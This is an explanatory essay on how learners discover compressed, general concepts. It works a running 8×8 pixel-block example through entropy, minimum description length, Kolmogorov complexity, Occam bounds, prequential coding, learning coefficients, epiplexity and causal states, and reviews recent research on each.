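# How learning agents discover compressed, general concepts from raw data

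## What does it mean for a learner to discover a concept?

Concept discovery is the process by which a learner comes to describe raw observations, such as pixels, text or sensor readings, with a few general variables. An infant starts with patches of light and sound and within a couple of years talks about dogs and cups. A neural network that learns only to predict its data often develops internal signals that people recognise as standing for familiar things. Information theory, machine learning, psychology and the philosophy of science each have an account of this process, but the accounts do not always describe the same achievement.

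Take a screen of 8×8 pixels, each black or white, on which every frame shows one black 2×2 block on a white ground and nothing else. A camera that records each pixel separately needs 64 bits per frame, a bit being the answer to one yes-or-no question. But the block's top-left corner can sit in only seven rows and seven columns. Only 49 frames ever occur, and a choice among 49 takes about 5.6 bits. A learner that has worked this out can throw away the pixels, keep the position, and redraw any frame without error. "Position" is the concept. No single pixel contains it, and it applies to frames the learner has never seen as well as to those it has. (The 5.6 bits assume that the rule "one block per frame" is already common knowledge; a full accounting, the description length, also charges for stating the rule.)

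A concept here is a reusable part of a learner's description of its data that applies to many observations, so a stored copy of one frame would not qualify. An abstraction is a map from detailed states to a smaller description that keeps some distinctions and drops others, such as a rule that maps each frame to the block's row and ignores its column. A representation is the set of internal variables a learner uses to encode an input, such as the activations of a network's units when it receives a frame. A latent variable is one that a model uses to explain observations but that is not observed directly. For a learner that sees only pixels, the block's position is latent. An agent is a learner that also acts, so its choices affect what it sees next, as they would if it could push the block. Whether agents form a natural kind, a category that reflects how the world is organised and not only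 the interests of those who classify, is a separate dispute.

Philosophers use the word "concept" more widely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* entry lists three main views, on which concepts are mental representations, abilities, or abstract objects that thoughts express. A learner that sorted frames correctly by row, but had no inner variable that stood for the row, would have the concept on the abilities view but not on the representation view. The representation view is the default in cognitive science and the closest to the definition above. The screen is also an easy case for the theory, because a block is either in row three or it isn't, so "row three" has a strict definition. Many human concepts seem to have none. People judge apples to be more typical fruit than plums and classify them faster, which a definition of "fruit" doesn't explain.

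### Measuring the screen in bits

The entropy of a random variable X measures how uncertain its value is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The entropy of m possible values is highest when all are equally likely, and it then equals log₂ m. If the block visits every position equally often, the frame has an entropy of log₂ 49 ≈ 5.61 bits. Entropy is a property of the source, not of any one message. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, note that a source with two possible messages has an entropy of at most one bit, however complicated those messages are.

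*Divergence, Entropy, Information* (Chodrow, 2017) derives the same quantity from a guessing game. A player assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes, then receives a penalty when the outcome is revealed. Minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome is the only penalty, up to rescaling, that depends solely on that probability and rewards the player for stating honest beliefs. Entropy is the smallest achievable average penalty. Since −log₂ p is also the ideal code length for an outcome of probability p, predicting outcomes well is equivalent to encoding them briefly.

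Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows Y:

H(X|Y) = −Σ p(x,y) log₂ p(x|y)

A learner that knows the block's row is uncertain only about its column, which leaves log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 bits, half of the original uncertainty. If the screen also flickers, so that each pixel flips independently with a probability of 1%, a learner that knows the block's exact position still faces 0.081 bits of uncertainty for each of the 64 pixels, or 5.17 bits per frame. No concept will remove this uncertainty, because the flips follow no pattern.

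Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), is the amount by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. If the flicker-free screen is cut down the middle, the left half is blank three times in seven and otherwise shows a whole block or the edge of one, which gives it an entropy of 3.73 bits. Seeing the right half reduces a learner's uncertainty about the left half to 1.88 bits, so the halves share 1.85 bits. Mutual information is symmetric, and it is zero exactly when the variables are independent, as the block's row and column are here.

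Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if neither carries any information about the other for someone who knows the third. On the flickering screen, the two halves are independent given the position. A learner who knows the position can't use stray pixels on the left to predict stray pixels on the right, so any information one half carries about the other comes through the position. Extra knowledge can also create dependence, as Chodrow notes. Row and column are independent, but once a learner knows whether the two numbers are equal, the row carries 0.59 bits of information about the column.

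The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the cost of holding belief q when the truth is p:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)]

A learner that thinks all 2⁶⁴ pictures are equally likely uses 64 bits for each frame when 5.61 would be enough, and the difference, 58.4 bits, is the divergence. Divergence is not symmetric. If the screen showed random pictures and the learner was certain that every frame would show a single block, the divergence would be infinite, because the learner would have assigned zero probability to nearly every picture it saw. Divergence also determines how fast evidence accumulates against a wrong belief. The chance that a random screen would show n single-block frames in a row is 2 to the power −58.4n. Maximum likelihood, the usual method for fitting a predictive model, amounts to minimising the divergence between the observed data and the model.

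No abstraction can add information. Chodrow proves this as the data processing inequality: if Z is any function of Y, then Z carries no more information about X than Y does. A learner that discovers "position" therefore knows nothing about the frame that the pixels did not already contain. It has the same information in a better form, but these measures cannot detect the improvement. Numbering the 49 positions in a scrambled order leaves every quantity above unchanged. Chodrow considers this indifference to labels one of the theory's strengths, but an account of concepts also has to explain why some labelings are more useful than others. If the block moves one column to the right with each frame, a learner that uses rows and columns can predict most frames with the rule "add one to the column", while a learner with scrambled numbers needs a table of 49 entries.

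### Four demands on a good concept

Someone who calls position a good concept for this screen might mean that it shortens the description, supports prediction and action, matches what generated the data, or would be found by other learners too. All four can be true of the plain screen, and it is easy to confuse them, but small changes to the screen can make some of them false while others stay true.

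The scrambled numbering already shows that a short description need not be useful for prediction. The difference grows when an agent has to act. An agent that earns a reward for pressing a button whenever the block lies wholly in the left half needs only the answer to one yes-or-no question, which carries 0.99 bits. It can forget the rest, although it could not redraw the frame from that answer. On the flickering screen, by contrast, an exact record needs almost as many bits for the flicker as for the position, and the bits for the flicker don't improve prediction.

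Matching the source is a stricter requirement than either. Suppose program A generates each frame by drawing a row and a column at random. Program B draws a column from 1 to 7 and a shift from 0 to 6, adds them, subtracts 7 if the total exceeds 7, and uses the result as the row. Both programs show each of the 49 frames equally often, and both use two independent numbers of 2.81 bits each, so an observer can't tell them apart by watching the frames. But if someone intervenes in the program to raise the column by one, the block moves only sideways under A, while under B it also moves down (or from the bottom row back to the top). *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the same problem in neural networks, where two representations can be equivalent on all observations and still imply different effects for an intervention.

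A network may also predict well without having learned a single unified concept. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) hypothesizes that standard training tends to produce fractured representations, in which separate mechanisms perform a function that one reused concept could perform. For example, the network might use one detector for blocks near the edge of the screen and an unrelated one for blocks in the middle, and still predict correctly in both places.

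Agreement among learners also doesn't guarantee that their concepts match the world. *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (Shani, 2026) used nine mathematical methods to sort everyday items into categories and compared the results with human judgments. Four of the methods put "crowbar" among the birds. All four used the same word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words, and the embedding for "crowbar" was close to those for birds because the word starts with "crow". Its similarity to "crow" was 0.735 (the maximum is 1), while its similarity to other tools never exceeded 0.32. The four methods' agreement was therefore evidence of little other than what their shared input contained.

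### Models that predict alike and differ inside

Programs A and B are a toy case of a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine raised about science as a whole. In *On empirically equivalent systems of the world*, Quine (1975) considered the thesis that every scientific theory has a rival that makes the same observable predictions, contradicts it, and is more than a rewording of it. The last condition rules out rivals such as a physical theory with the words "electron" and "molecule" swapped throughout. The new text contradicts the old one, but swapping the words back removes the conflict. Quine left open whether our overall theory of the world must have a rival that no redefinition of terms could reconcile with it.

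By that standard, A and B do not differ deeply when considered only as accounts of the frames, because the row and column determine the shift, and the column and shift determine the row. But neither the row nor the column alone gives any information about the shift, so a learner that represents frames by row and column has no single concept that corresponds to "shift".

A cleaner example comes from real physics, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* takes it from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. Newton's mechanics makes exactly the same predictions whether the universe as a whole is at rest or moves at a constant velocity, so no observation could favour one over the other.

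*Quine's Underdetermination Thesis* (Johannesson, 2022) answers a large part of Quine's question with a proof. The proof starts with a theory that postulates infinitely many unobservable things, such as numbers. It makes a copy that attributes everything to "numbers\*" and denies that numbers exist, which so far only rewords the theory. It then adds arithmetic about another set of objects, and a sentence in that arithmetic which encodes the claim that the enlarged theory is consistent. The observable predictions stay the same, but by a corollary of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the original theory cannot interpret the new one, so no dictionary can translate the new theory back into the original. The proof covers every consistent theory that postulates infinitely many theoretical entities and whose axioms a computer could list. Any straightforward axiomatization of general relativity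 qualifies, since it needs the real numbers.

The proof shows that rivals exist, but not that a learner would ever adopt one. A physicist or an infant is unlikely to arrive at a theory with a consistency statement added to it, and Johannesson grants that the added arithmetic is in an obvious sense superfluous, although a reformulation can disguise this. The philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin raised a related objection in 1991. New instruments change what counts as observable, so two theories that are equivalent today may not stay so, and even theories with identical consequences can differ in how well the rest of our knowledge supports them. Quine himself thought that people choose among possible revisions of their beliefs by simplicity, familiarity and scope. That may well be right, but it doesn't settle which concepts a learner will discover, because two learners will then agree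 only if they find the same things simple.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, restate the problem for learners of this kind. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each build a probabilistic model of the same environment. Their models assign the same probability to every observation, and their latent variables may still be completely different. Nothing in the shared predictions entitles Alice to assume that her concepts have counterparts in Bob's model. (Wentworth and Lorell go on to prove that latents which meet certain conditions, natural latents, escape this predicament.)

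### Signs that learners agree anyway

Wentworth and Lorell point out that language works at all, and that babies learn new words from only a handful of examples. Nearly all the work of picking out candidate meanings must therefore happen before the child hears the word.

A word could apply to any subset of the screen's 49 frames, so it has 2⁴⁹ possible meanings. A yes-or-no label on a randomly chosen frame gives at most one bit of information, so a learner that considered every meaning equally likely would need labels for all 49 frames. If a child reliably gets the word right after five such labels, the child can have started with at most 2⁵ = 32 equally likely candidates. Something must have already ruled out the other 560 trillion or so meanings. Since adults and children end up using words alike, it must have ruled out roughly the same meanings for each of them.

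Wentworth and Lorell add that neural networks appear to contain many concepts that people can interpret. They also note that engineers have had success grafting and merging separate networks, which would be surprising if each network had its own way of representing concepts.

These facts are evidence against the idea that concepts are arbitrary, but they are weaker evidence about learners in general. Two children share a species, a language community and a world of medium-sized solid objects, and today's networks learn from much the same human output, so part of the agreement may have the same explanation as the crowbar among the birds. Learners can also use words in the same way while working differently inside. Learners built like A and B could both always use "row" correctly, even though only A has a variable for it.

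### Competing mathematical languages

Researchers have not agreed on a mathematics of concepts that could settle such questions. Shani's survey starts from what concepts let a mind or machine do, and lists thirteen operations that recur in animal cognition, human psychology and AI, including similarity, categorization, composition, generalization, inference and revision. It then compares ten frameworks. The first three below treat a concept as self-contained content, the next four as a place in a web of relations, and the last three as the outcome of a process. None of the ten supports all thirteen operations without additions.

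| Framework | What a concept is | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry | A point or region in a space | How concepts combine and enter into reasoning |
| Probability | A distribution over observations or hypotheses | Composition and higher-order organisation |
| Information theory | A compressed code that keeps relevant distinctions | The internal organisation of the code |
| Logic | A predicate with formal rules | Graded boundaries, similarity, learning from data |
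| Graphs | A node with its links | Degrees of similarity, uncertainty |
| Algebra | An element that combines under fixed laws | Continuous variation, uncertainty, learning |
| Category theory | An object characterised by its mappings to others | Similarity, uncertainty, grounding in the world |
| Dynamical systems | A state that emerges and stabilises over time | Symbolic relations, composition, hierarchy |
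| Optimization | Whatever best serves an objective | The structure of the concept itself |
| Game theory | A convention among interacting agents | The concept's form inside each agent |

Information theory leaves a gap because counting bits gives no reason to prefer rows and columns over an arbitrary list of 49 labels, such as the scrambled numbering.

Shani's categorization test covered every framework except game theory, which has no natural account of the task. Accuracy ranged from 0.25 for category theory to 0.80 for probability and 0.83 for optimization. The top two methods were trained with human category labels, so Shani does not treat the scores as a ranking. Among the six methods trained without these labels, geometry (0.61) and graphs (0.55) scored highest. These are the two frameworks that the survey classifies as naturally supporting categorization, and Shani takes their scores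 as a sign that the classification predicts performance. But graphs beat dynamical systems by only about 0.01, and the methods used different auxiliary data, some of which covered as little as 60% of the items.

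## Why should compressing data produce concepts that generalise?

A reason to prefer rows and columns over the scrambled numbering appears once the learner also has to pay for the rule it uses. The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, selects the model M of the data D that minimises

L(M) + L(D|M)

Here L(M) is the number of bits needed to state the model, and L(D|M) is the number needed to encode the data using the model. A message in this format is called a two-part code.

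Suppose it takes 200 bits to write down the rule that every frame shows one black 2×2 block on white. A learner without the rule needs 64 bits to record each frame, while a learner with it needs 5.6 bits to record the block's position. For three frames, the raw pixels take fewer bits in total, 192 against 217. From the fourth frame, the concept of position makes the total description shorter, at 222 bits against 256, and the difference grows by 58 bits with each further frame.

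Counting the model's own length in the total also stops a learner from reading too much into its data. If ten frames have shown ten different positions, the learner could add a list to its model saying that only those ten occur. Choosing ten positions out of 49 takes 33 bits, but the list saves only 2.3 bits per frame, or 23 bits so far, so adding it makes the total description longer. The essay *Occam's Razor* makes the same point with coins. If a coin lands heads, tails, tails, heads, heads, tails, the theory that someone fixed it to land in exactly that order makes the result 64 times more probable than the theory that the coin is fair. An extra bit in the theory is justified only if it at least doubles the probability of the data.

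Description length also distinguishes rows and columns from the scrambled numbering, which entropy could not do. For the block that moves one column per frame, the rule "add one to the column" is much shorter than the scrambled learner's table, which takes about 275 bits.

### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x and then halts, on some fixed general-purpose computer. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity because a short program can print it. Most strings can barely be compressed, because there are far fewer short programs than longer strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by ten bits or more.

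Ray Solomonoff turned program length into a theory of prediction in 1964. His prior gives a string x the probability

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

where the sum runs over all programs p whose output begins with x, and |p| is the length of p in bits. A program that is one bit shorter therefore starts with twice the weight. As data arrive, the learner drops the programs that got something wrong and predicts with the rest. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* proves that choosing the shortest possible two-part description agrees with Bayesian reasoning from this prior, provided that the data look like a random draw from the chosen hypothesis. Neither method is usable as it stands, since no general procedure can compute K(x). Practical versions have to restrict the models or the computing time.

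### Short in which language?

The length of a program depends on the programming language, but the invariance theorem bounds the difference. A program in one language can begin with an interpreter for another, so changing the language changes K(x) by at most a constant, which depends on the two languages and not on x. If a poorly suited language adds 1,000 bits to the one-block rule, the learner adopts the rule at the 21st frame instead of the fourth. With enough data, learners with different languages will all adopt the rule.

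They may express it differently. The row-and-column account of the moving block and the scrambled account differ in length by a few hundred bits, however many frames arrive. In a language with the scrambled order built in, the scrambled account would be shorter, and no amount of data would reverse that. So the constant set aside in the theorem can determine which concepts a learner uses.

*Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024) takes the objection further. It defines a vocabulary as a set of facts from which a learner builds its descriptions. If the vocabulary contains every possible fact, every behaviour has a one-word description, and complexity has nothing to do with how well a description generalises. The paper also cites Jan Leike's work on AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans with Solomonoff's prior. Leike showed that AIXI is optimal only by a measure that uses the same universal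 computer as the agent, which makes any claim about its performance subjective.

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, remove part of the arbitrariness for transformers, the networks behind most language models. They prove that there are ways of assigning code lengths to a transformer's weights that compress any dataset as well as any other two-part code, up to a constant, as the network's size limits grow. They acknowledge that the constant may matter for real networks and datasets. On an algorithmic task, their objective favoured a compact, hand-built solution that generalised well, but standard training from random weights failed to find it.

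### From short to general

So far the savings concern data that the learner has already seen. The Occam bound extends them to new data. Take a classifier h and n examples drawn independently from one source. If someone fixes h in advance, the chance that its true error rate exceeds its error rate on the examples by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). But a learner picks h after looking at the examples, so the guarantee has to cover every candidate at once. The trick is to divide a total failure probability δ among the candidates, with a share of 2^(−|h|)δ for a hypothesis whose code is |h| bits long. As long as no codeword is the beginning of another, these shares add up to at most δ. Solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis satisfies

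true error − training error ≤ √[(|h| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

With 200 bits, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the gap is at most about 8 percentage points. With 1,000 bits, it is at most 19. For a network with a million 16-bit weights, the formula gives a limit of about 2,350 points, which guarantees nothing.

The derivation works because short hypotheses are scarce. At most 2²⁰⁰ of them have 200-bit codes, so it is unlikely that one of them fits 10,000 examples by luck. This argument doesn't assume that the world is simple, but it does require the code to be fixed before the data arrive, because someone who chose the code afterwards could give any hypothesis a one-bit name. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* therefore defines a hypothesis's length relative to a fixed representation scheme.

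Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, think that many explanations of deep learning overlook this. Large networks often fit their training data perfectly and still predict well, and a popular explanation is that training favours the simplest of the networks that fit. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the classical theorems connect generalisation to the simplicity of a whole class of models. They find no such theorem for the simplicity of an individual model, such as small weights or a short description, and argue that the word "simplicity" is being used in place of one. The Occam bound is consistent with their argument, since its guarantee holds because there are few short codes, not because a hypothesis with a short code is better in itself. Similarly, according to *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026), learners that start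 with a very rich class must divide it into a sequence of simpler classes before they trade fit against simplicity.

### Weak hypotheses and short ones

Bennett (2023), in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, argues that learners should choose the weakest hypothesis that gets the known cases right, rather than the shortest. Weakness is the number of more detailed statements that a hypothesis leaves open. "All things are blue crabs" is short but not weak, because it rules out nearly everything.

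The proof assumes that all tasks expressible in the learner's vocabulary are equally likely. The learner wants a hypothesis that fits both the known part of a task and the unknown remainder. If a hypothesis fits the known part and permits k decisions in situations outside it, it is compatible with 2^k ways of completing the task. The hypothesis that permits the most such decisions, called the weakest, therefore has the best chance of fitting the remainder. Bennett tested this on binary arithmetic with four bits of input and four of output, which gives 16 cases. After 14 examples of addition, the weakest hypothesis recovered the whole operation in 68% of trials and the shortest in 24%. For multiplication the figures were 46% and 21%. After only six examples of addition, the two performed almost equally (11% and 10%).

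Whether preferring short rules helps depends largely on which tasks are assumed to be likely. If arbitrary lookup tables are as likely as addition, the preference can't help on average, and the case for compression has always been that regular tasks are more likely than arbitrary ones. Preferring weak rules did work better than preferring short ones on addition, which is about as regular as a task can be. But Bennett measured length in propositional logic, which has no symbol for addition, and short rules might have done better in a language suited to arithmetic.

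Bennett's later paper offers a way to reconcile the two ideas. A creature with a finite vocabulary benefits from using its shortest expressions for the constraints it can use most widely, so natural selection would favour such vocabularies. Short hypotheses would then generalise because weak hypotheses already had short expressions in the language. If that is right, the choice of language is not arbitrary, but the success of compression depends on how the language evolved, which compression itself doesn't explain.

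### Pricing a network without writing down its weights

The Occam bound was useless for the million-weight network because it counted 16 bits for every weight. Prequential coding (short for "predictive sequential") avoids encoding the weights. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains it with a sender and a receiver who start with identical untrained networks and the same training procedure. Both have the inputs, but only the sender has the labels. The sender encodes the first label using the network's current prediction, which takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the network gave to that label. The receiver decodes the label, both train their networks on it, and they repeat the process for the next one. At the end, the receiver has all the labels and the same trained network as the sender, though the sender never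 transmitted any weights.

In the screen example, the model's length shows up as extra bits in the early frames, which the learner predicts badly because it has not yet learned the rule. Suppose the learner gives the one-block rule a prior probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰ and otherwise treats all pictures as equally likely. It needs 64 bits to encode each of the first three frames, 30 for the fourth, and 5.6 for each one after that. The excess over 5.6 bits per frame adds up to 200 bits, the length of the rule.

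Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to image classifiers in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*. Their prequential regret is the total prequential code length of the training labels minus their code length under the final network. They prove that, for a network that fits its training labels almost perfectly, the expected regret is at least as large as the expected description length of the trained weights. The code behind that description length assigns short codewords to weights that the training procedure often produces from the same inputs when the labels vary. The proof also requires the network to give its training labels at least as much probability as someone who knew only the inputs and the final weights could. Nobody can check this condition directly for a real network, but it fails if the network fits badly or has memorised so much that its weights reveal the labels.

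Yang and colleagues also derive a bound on test error. For deterministic training, their formula includes the information needed to specify which examples were in the training set, and this term is so large that the bound never rules out a test error of 100%. Their experiments are stronger evidence. They trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, varying depth, batch size and other settings. The regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the generalisation gap, whether the gap was measured in loss or in classification error. The best rival measure, which builds on the information bottleneck (a trade-off between compressing an input and keeping what matters about its label), reached 0.84 and 0.72 respectively. For 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the regret's correlations with the gap were 0.9 or more. Three of those networks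 had a negative regret, which can't bound any description length, and all three had failed to fit their training data.

Part of this correlation follows from how the prequential cost is defined. Each term is the loss of a partly trained network on examples it hasn't seen yet, so subtracting the final training loss gives roughly a generalisation gap measured during training. The result shows that the gap can be estimated from the training data alone, which is useful in practice, but it is weaker evidence that short descriptions cause networks to generalise.

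The choice of what to subtract also matters. Donoway and colleagues subtract the final network's loss on fresh test data to get the excess description length. When the labels are random, this is near zero because there is nothing general to learn, whereas the regret of a network that memorises them is large because it ends up fitting labels it could never have predicted.

### How precisely must one state the weights?

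Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, prices a trained network by the shape of the loss around its final weights. Consider all nearby settings of the weights whose loss is at most ε higher. If this region is large, a rough statement of the weights will do, and a rough statement takes few bits. As ε shrinks, the volume of the region follows the law

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

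The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, and its multiplicity m makes a smaller correction. Specifying the weights precisely enough to place them in the region takes about λ log₂(1/ε) bits.

In a model with two weights, if the excess loss is w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. Making the tolerance a hundred times stricter then takes 6.6 more bits. If the excess loss is just w₁², the second weight has no effect, the region is a strip of width 2√ε, and λ = ½, so the same change takes 3.3 more bits. In classical statistical models, all d parameters matter and λ = d/2. Neural networks have many redundant directions, so their λ can be far below half their number of weights. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) prove in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* that a two-part code exists whose excess over the ideal code grows as λ log n with the number of examples n, compared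 with (d/2) log n in the classical result.

λ can be estimated for a real network by running a noisy version of training that keeps the weights near the trained solution, and measuring how much the loss rises on average. These estimates were compared with a direct test of compressibility on the Pythia language models, which have up to 6.9 billion weights. The test rounds every weight to one of a limited set of values and finds the smallest set that keeps the rise in loss below 0.5. Over a large range of training checkpoints, the relation between the two measures was nearly linear (R² = 0.98). But the estimates are sensitive to their settings, and no one knows the true λ of a large transformer.

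Urdshals and colleagues point out that a network can reach the same loss by memorising its data or by finding a general solution that uses fewer of its weights; in "grokking", a network switches from memorising to the general solution late in training. Measuring λ might distinguish the two solutions. But in the Pythia models λ rose during training, so the later checkpoints, which had learned more, were harder to compress. A low description length is therefore evidence of a good concept only when the models being compared predict equally well.

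### Separating structure from noise

A total description length also doesn't show how much there was to learn. On the flickering screen, each frame takes 5.6 bits for the block's position and another 5.2 for the flicker, so a thousand frames take about 11,000 bits. Only about 200 of those bits describe the rule. A thousand frames of pure static take 64,000 bits and contain no rule, but entropy and Kolmogorov complexity both rank the static higher.

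Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, separate the two parts for an observer with limited computing time. Among all programs that can produce and evaluate probabilities for the data X within a time limit T, let P\* be the one that minimises |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]. This is the two-part code again, with a deadline. The epiplexity of the data is the length of the winning program, and the time-bounded entropy is the expected cost of the data under it:

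S_T(X) = |P\*|  and  H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P\*(X)]

Static has high entropy and almost no epiplexity. A blank screen has almost none of either.

An older measure called sophistication also separates structure from randomness, but it assumes unlimited computing. If a pseudorandom generator produces the static from a short secret seed, the static has a short program and therefore low Kolmogorov complexity, but no feasible observer could find the pattern. Finzi and colleagues prove that for any observer limited to polynomial time, the output of a secure generator has nearly maximal entropy and nearly constant epiplexity, so it looks like noise to that observer.

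Finzi and colleagues use the definition to resolve three paradoxes, in which a theorem of classical information theory seems to contradict what people see in practice. One theorem is that no deterministic process can add information, which is why "position" was no more informative than the pixels. Yet AlphaZero reached superhuman chess from the rules and self-play alone, and what it learned is stored in megabytes of weights. For an observer with limited computing power, computation does create information. Finzi and colleagues showed this with cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that update by a fixed rule according to each cell and its two neighbours. They gave a network a row of 64 cells and trained it to predict the row 48 steps later, using three rules whose programs are almost identical in length. The network learned to predict the result of rule 15 almost at once, but never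 improved on rule 30. On rule 54 its loss kept falling slowly, a sign of high epiplexity.

Classical theory also holds that the order of data does not affect its total information. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers on chess games written with either the moves or the final board first. Working out the board from the moves is routine, but the reverse is hard. The board-first version had higher entropy and higher epiplexity, except when the transformers were trained with little compute and probably learned only surface statistics.

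The third paradox is that a model trained to match its data can learn something beyond the process that generated them. A detective novelist can choose the murderer first and invent the clues afterwards, but a reader who wants to predict the murderer's name has to work it out from the clues. In one experiment, networks predicted sequences of eight symbols and received a table of transition probabilities with some parts missing. They learned to use the table where it was complete and to estimate the missing probabilities from the sequence, although the program that generated the sequence did no estimating.

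### Gliders

Conway's Game of Life is the case closest to concept discovery. Each cell on a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive, and the whole rule fits in a sentence. An observer with enough time can predict the grid by running the rule, but one with less time has to learn that some patterns stay still, others blink, and others, called gliders, travel across the grid. That observer also has to learn how fast gliders move and what happens when they collide. Predicting the grid this way takes a longer program than running the rule. The rule contains no concept of a glider, and the observer needs one only because running the rule takes too long.

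Finzi and colleagues haven't proved that the Game of Life meets their formal definition of emergence, but they found the predicted pattern with rule 54. When networks had to predict the final row directly, their epiplexity rose as their compute budget grew. Past a certain budget, networks that wrote out the intermediate rows suddenly did better and their epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because they had learned the short rule and ran it. The best concepts for the same data can therefore depend on the learner's budget. Finzi and colleagues expect such reversals to be rare with natural data, which no real observer could simulate by brute force.

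### Does more structure mean better transfer?

The simplest estimate of epiplexity is the area between a training run's loss curve and its final level, the same sum that gave 200 bits for the one-block rule. The area is zero for static because the loss never falls, and small for a trivial pattern because the loss falls at once. This estimate is heuristic. A stricter method, requential coding, trains a student network on data that a teacher network generates, and adds up the divergence between their predictions at each step. This typically takes two to ten times as long as the loss-curve method. The loss-curve estimate is usually several times larger, but the two methods tend to rank datasets similarly.

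Web text had the most epiplexity of three datasets when measured by the stricter method, followed by chess games and then small images. Over 99% of the information in the images was random detail in the pixels. Finzi and colleagues suggest that this difference in epiplexity is why training on text helps with so many other tasks while training on images does not, although text and images differ in many other ways.

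The chess networks allow a more controlled test because both versions of the training data contained the same games. After further training, the two networks did equally well on chess puzzles, but the board-first network was clearly more accurate at judging which side was ahead, a task further from its original training. In another comparison, a method that favours training data on which the loss is falling fastest produced a language model with higher epiplexity and better results on unfamiliar tasks and texts. The better results are more informative than the higher epiplexity, because the epiplexity estimate almost directly measures falling loss.

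These few favourable comparisons do not yet establish a law. Epiplexity counts all kinds of structure, and Finzi and colleagues stress that the structure a model extracts may be irrelevant to the next task. In *Compositional Objectives*, Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian (2026) demonstrate this problem for a fast approximation of epiplexity that can serve as a training objective. They construct two representations with identical scores, but a simple classifier sorts every input correctly with one and performs at chance with the other.

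## What must a compressed description keep so that an agent can predict and act?

A description can be short and rich in structure and still leave out the one fact that the next task requires. Statisticians call a summary that avoids this a sufficient statistic. A function T of the data X is sufficient for a quantity Y if it carries all the information about Y that the data carry:

I(T;Y) = I(X;Y)

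A sufficient statistic is minimal if it can be computed from every other sufficient statistic, so it draws no unnecessary distinctions. Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias ten times and wants to predict the eleventh toss. There are 1,024 possible sequences, but only the number of heads matters, and that has 11 possible values.

### Grouping pasts by their futures

For a learner that watches a stream of observations, an obvious choice of Y is everything still to come. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, build a theory of patterns on that choice. Two pasts belong to the same causal state when they give the same distribution over futures:

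P(future | past₁) = P(future | past₂)

The causal state is a predictive state, a summary of the past that keeps all the information relevant to predicting the future. "Causal" here means only that one kind of event follows another with some regular probability, and the theory involves no interventions.

This criterion can discard information that is useful for compression. If every frame on the 8×8 screen shows the block in a fresh random position, all pasts have the same future, so there is only one causal state. Recording the position still shortens the description of each frame, but a learner that only has to predict later frames can forget it. If the block instead moves one column to the right with each frame, and returns to the left edge of the same row, each position leads to a different future, so there are 49 causal states.

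Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that no predictor can match the accuracy of the causal states with less memory. A grouping that predicts as well cannot combine two pasts with different distributions over futures, because its forecast would be wrong for at least one of them. So each of its groups must lie inside a single causal state, and splitting a causal state can only raise the entropy. The entropy of the causal states, called the statistical complexity, is therefore the least memory that optimal prediction requires. The current state and the next observation determine the next state, so the learner can update its summary without revisiting the history.

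The even process shows how different this is from remembering recent events. It produces random strings of 0s and 1s in which every unbroken run of 1s has an even length. After an even number of 1s (including none), the next symbol is 0 or 1 with equal probability. After an odd number, it must be 1. These are the two causal states. The process spends two thirds of its time in the even state and one third in the odd state, so the statistical complexity is

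−(2/3) log₂ (2/3) − (1/3) log₂ (1/3) ≈ 0.918 bits

*Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (Barnett and Crutchfield, 2014) points out that no finite window of the past can replace those 0.918 bits. A learner that remembers only the last 20 symbols will see nothing but 1s about once in a thousand steps, and then it can't tell whether the run's length is odd or even. A longer window makes this failure rarer but never removes it. A learner with a single switch that flips at every 1 and resets at every 0 can always tell, once it has seen its first 0.

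The switch represents the parity of the current run, a concept that no single symbol contains. It also changes how the learner interprets each symbol. *Agentic Information Theory* (Crutchfield and Jurgens, 2025) defines the meaning of an observation as the causal state to which it takes the observer. A 1 that opens a pair and a 1 that completes a pair are the same symbol, but they lead to different states and so have different meanings.

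### How much is a bit of prediction worth?

Exact sufficiency is often too strict. On the flickering screen, a stray pixel far from the block changes a careful observer's belief about the block's position by around one part in a trillion. An exactly sufficient statistic for position must preserve that difference, so it keeps almost the whole frame. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of information theory in machine learning, motivates a softer criterion, the information bottleneck, by noting that most distributions don't have exact minimal sufficient statistics.

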